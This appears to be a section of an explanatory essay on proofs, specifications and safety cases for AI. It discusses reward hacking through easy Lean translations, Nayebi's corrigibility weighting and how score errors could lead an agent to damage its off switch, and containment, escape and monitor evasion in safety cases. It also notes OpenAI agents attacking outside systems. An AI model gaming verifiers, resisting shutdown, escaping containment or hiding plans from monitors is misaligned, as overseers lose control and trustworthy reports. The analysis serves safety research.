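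### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers are more reliable than tests, but they allow the same mismatch. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, checks that every step of a proof follows, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone writes it in Lean but forgets the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. An AI system asked to prove or refute the statement could then correctly refute it without addressing the intended theorem. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a statement that looks obviously true on paper may be false in Lean. Contradictory assumptions can instead make a statement trivially true. A theorem about ascending lists whose first number is greater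 than their last is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such lists.

Verified programs can fail in the same way. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program can still meet the specification by returning a list of zeros. The complete specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Programmers know this specification well, but most software has no equally short and complete description of what it should do.

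This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after researchers had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. The startup Axiom has reported something similar on a smaller scale. Its founding mathematician told Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that its system had in some cases solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours.

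OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of its proofs, covering about 42 percent of the main results according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, in some cases to clarify the conditions under which a result holds. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign in a proof step, but it would miss one in the theorem statement because it has nothing to compare the statement with.

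If a proof takes three hours of computing and a specialist needs a day to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, most of the work is checking the statement. Mathematicians are well placed to do this because their statements have advantages that a specification for a safe chatbot would lack. Mathematical statements are often short, build on definitions that many people have checked, and describe questions that others already understand.

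Quick proofs can also help find mistakes in a specification. A developer could ask an AI system to prove that an obviously bad program satisfies it. If the system succeeds, as it would with the program that always returns an empty list, the specification is too weak. This method finds only the faults that someone thinks to look for, but at a few hours per proof, developers could look for many.

Proof checking also creates a new way to hack a reward. If developers reward a model when the checker accepts its proofs, and also let it translate the problem into Lean, it can earn the reward by choosing a translation that is easy to prove. Every accepted proof would be valid, but the checker's verdict would only be a proxy for solving the original problem. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that people keep control of the specifications would prevent this only if people could read them well enough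 to notice that the translation had changed the problem.

### Properties that do not require a theory of human values

The gap between a specification and its purpose is smallest for narrow technical properties. Memory safety, for example, means roughly that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. This can be stated without knowing what the program is for, and hardly anyone wants a program to violate it. Similarly, a specification might require that an agent cannot change certain files or open a network connection. Proving this would require a model of the computer and the program, but not of the user's preferences.

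Such guarantees are modest. A memory-safe program can send spam, and an agent without network access can still write bad code. Someone also has to decide which files to protect. More useful agents tend to need more access, and limiting access does not restrict what an agent does with the access it has. The guarantees are still valuable because they hold regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

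Nayebi has tried to prove something more ambitious. The small set of objectives that he recommends in place of all human values is meant to secure corrigibility, the property that an AI system accepts correction and does not resist being switched off. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deferring to people by waiting for their approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
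3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact on its surroundings;
5. doing its task.

The agent must never sacrifice a higher-priority score to raise a lower-priority one. Weights that differ greatly in size can ensure this. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, and any violation lowers the relevant score by at least 0.1. Suppose also that the weights are 1 for the task, 11 for low impact, 121 for truthfulness, 1,331 for the off switch and 14,641 for deference. Damaging the switch then lowers the weighted total by at least 133.1 points, while the agent could gain at most 121 + 11 + 1 = 133 on the three lower-priority scores, so no improvement in the task can make the damage worthwhile.

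Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps of this kind, the best policy is corrigible in a game where a human can switch the agent off and neither of them sees everything, however rational the human is. He extends the result to many steps and to new agents that the first agent creates, and shows that small errors in learning or planning raise the bound on the probability of failure only linearly. He also proves that an unrestricted single reward cannot guarantee all the requirements of corrigibility. The weighted total in the example is also a single number, so the important difference is the restriction on its weights.

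The guarantee does not require defining everything people value, but it assumes that the agent optimises these five scores and that each score measures the right thing. Scores that developers learn from data are proxies too. The large weights on the top scores also magnify any errors in them. In the example, overrating deference by 0.01 adds 146 points, so an agent could accept the 133.1-point loss from damaging the off switch to gain deference that exists only in its mistaken score. Nayebi's bound allows for such errors, but it is useful only if they are very small in the situations that matter.

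Some of the scores also require judgement. To score low impact, for instance, someone has to decide which changes count as impact. Truthfulness in Nayebi's model covers only what follows from the facts of the game. A corrigible agent is no better than whoever controls it, since it would defer even to a thief who had stolen the controls. Nobody has shown how to build these priorities reliably into a large language model. Nayebi suggests using the reward from RLHF as the task score, below the four safety scores, but leaves open how many resources this would take at scale.

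### Safety cases

Proofs like these cover only part of what makes a system safe, so a safety case combines them with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use them to explain why their systems do not pose an unacceptable risk.

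A safety case might include the claim that an agent in training cannot do damage over the internet. A proof might show that the access rules block every connection. Inspections would then have to show that the computers enforce those rules, and a test team could attack the system to look for routes missing from the proof's model of the network. A monitoring system might catch the agent if everything else failed. Suppose containment fails in 1 percent of attempts and the monitor misses 5 percent of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in 0.05 percent of attempts. But an agent capable of escaping may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and the figure could then be as high as 1 percent. The proof about the access rules can't establish the right figure, so the safety case has to include an argument for it.

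In September 2026, after its agents attacked outside systems, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

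The Indian Express reports that, to address reward hacking, OpenAI recommends checking training data with agents and by hand, not rewarding hacks during training, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environments. It also recommends keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans from monitors. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on recognising a hack. A team that counts only edited tests as hacks will reward hard-coded answers, and the perfect-labels experiment showed that a model can learn to hack even when researchers remove every hack they find. Anyone who claims in a safety case that training did not reward hacks therefore has to specify what counts as a hack and how many the graders miss.

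The evidence in a safety case can also be wrong in ways readers can't see from its argument. OpenAI warns in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If a case relies on a model being too weak at programming to cause harm, tests that reject correct solutions make the model look safer than it is. An outsider might notice this if the developer published the tests, but would have to take the developer's word for a private evaluation.

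Unlike a formal proof, a safety case can include an argument that the specification is the right one. The developers of the login program could explain why a valid password is good evidence of ownership, report how often thieves steal passwords, and add a second check where the risk is too high. No machine can verify that argument the way it verifies a proof in Lean, so the argument's quality depends on the people who review it. Under OpenAI's proposal, the managers who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model.
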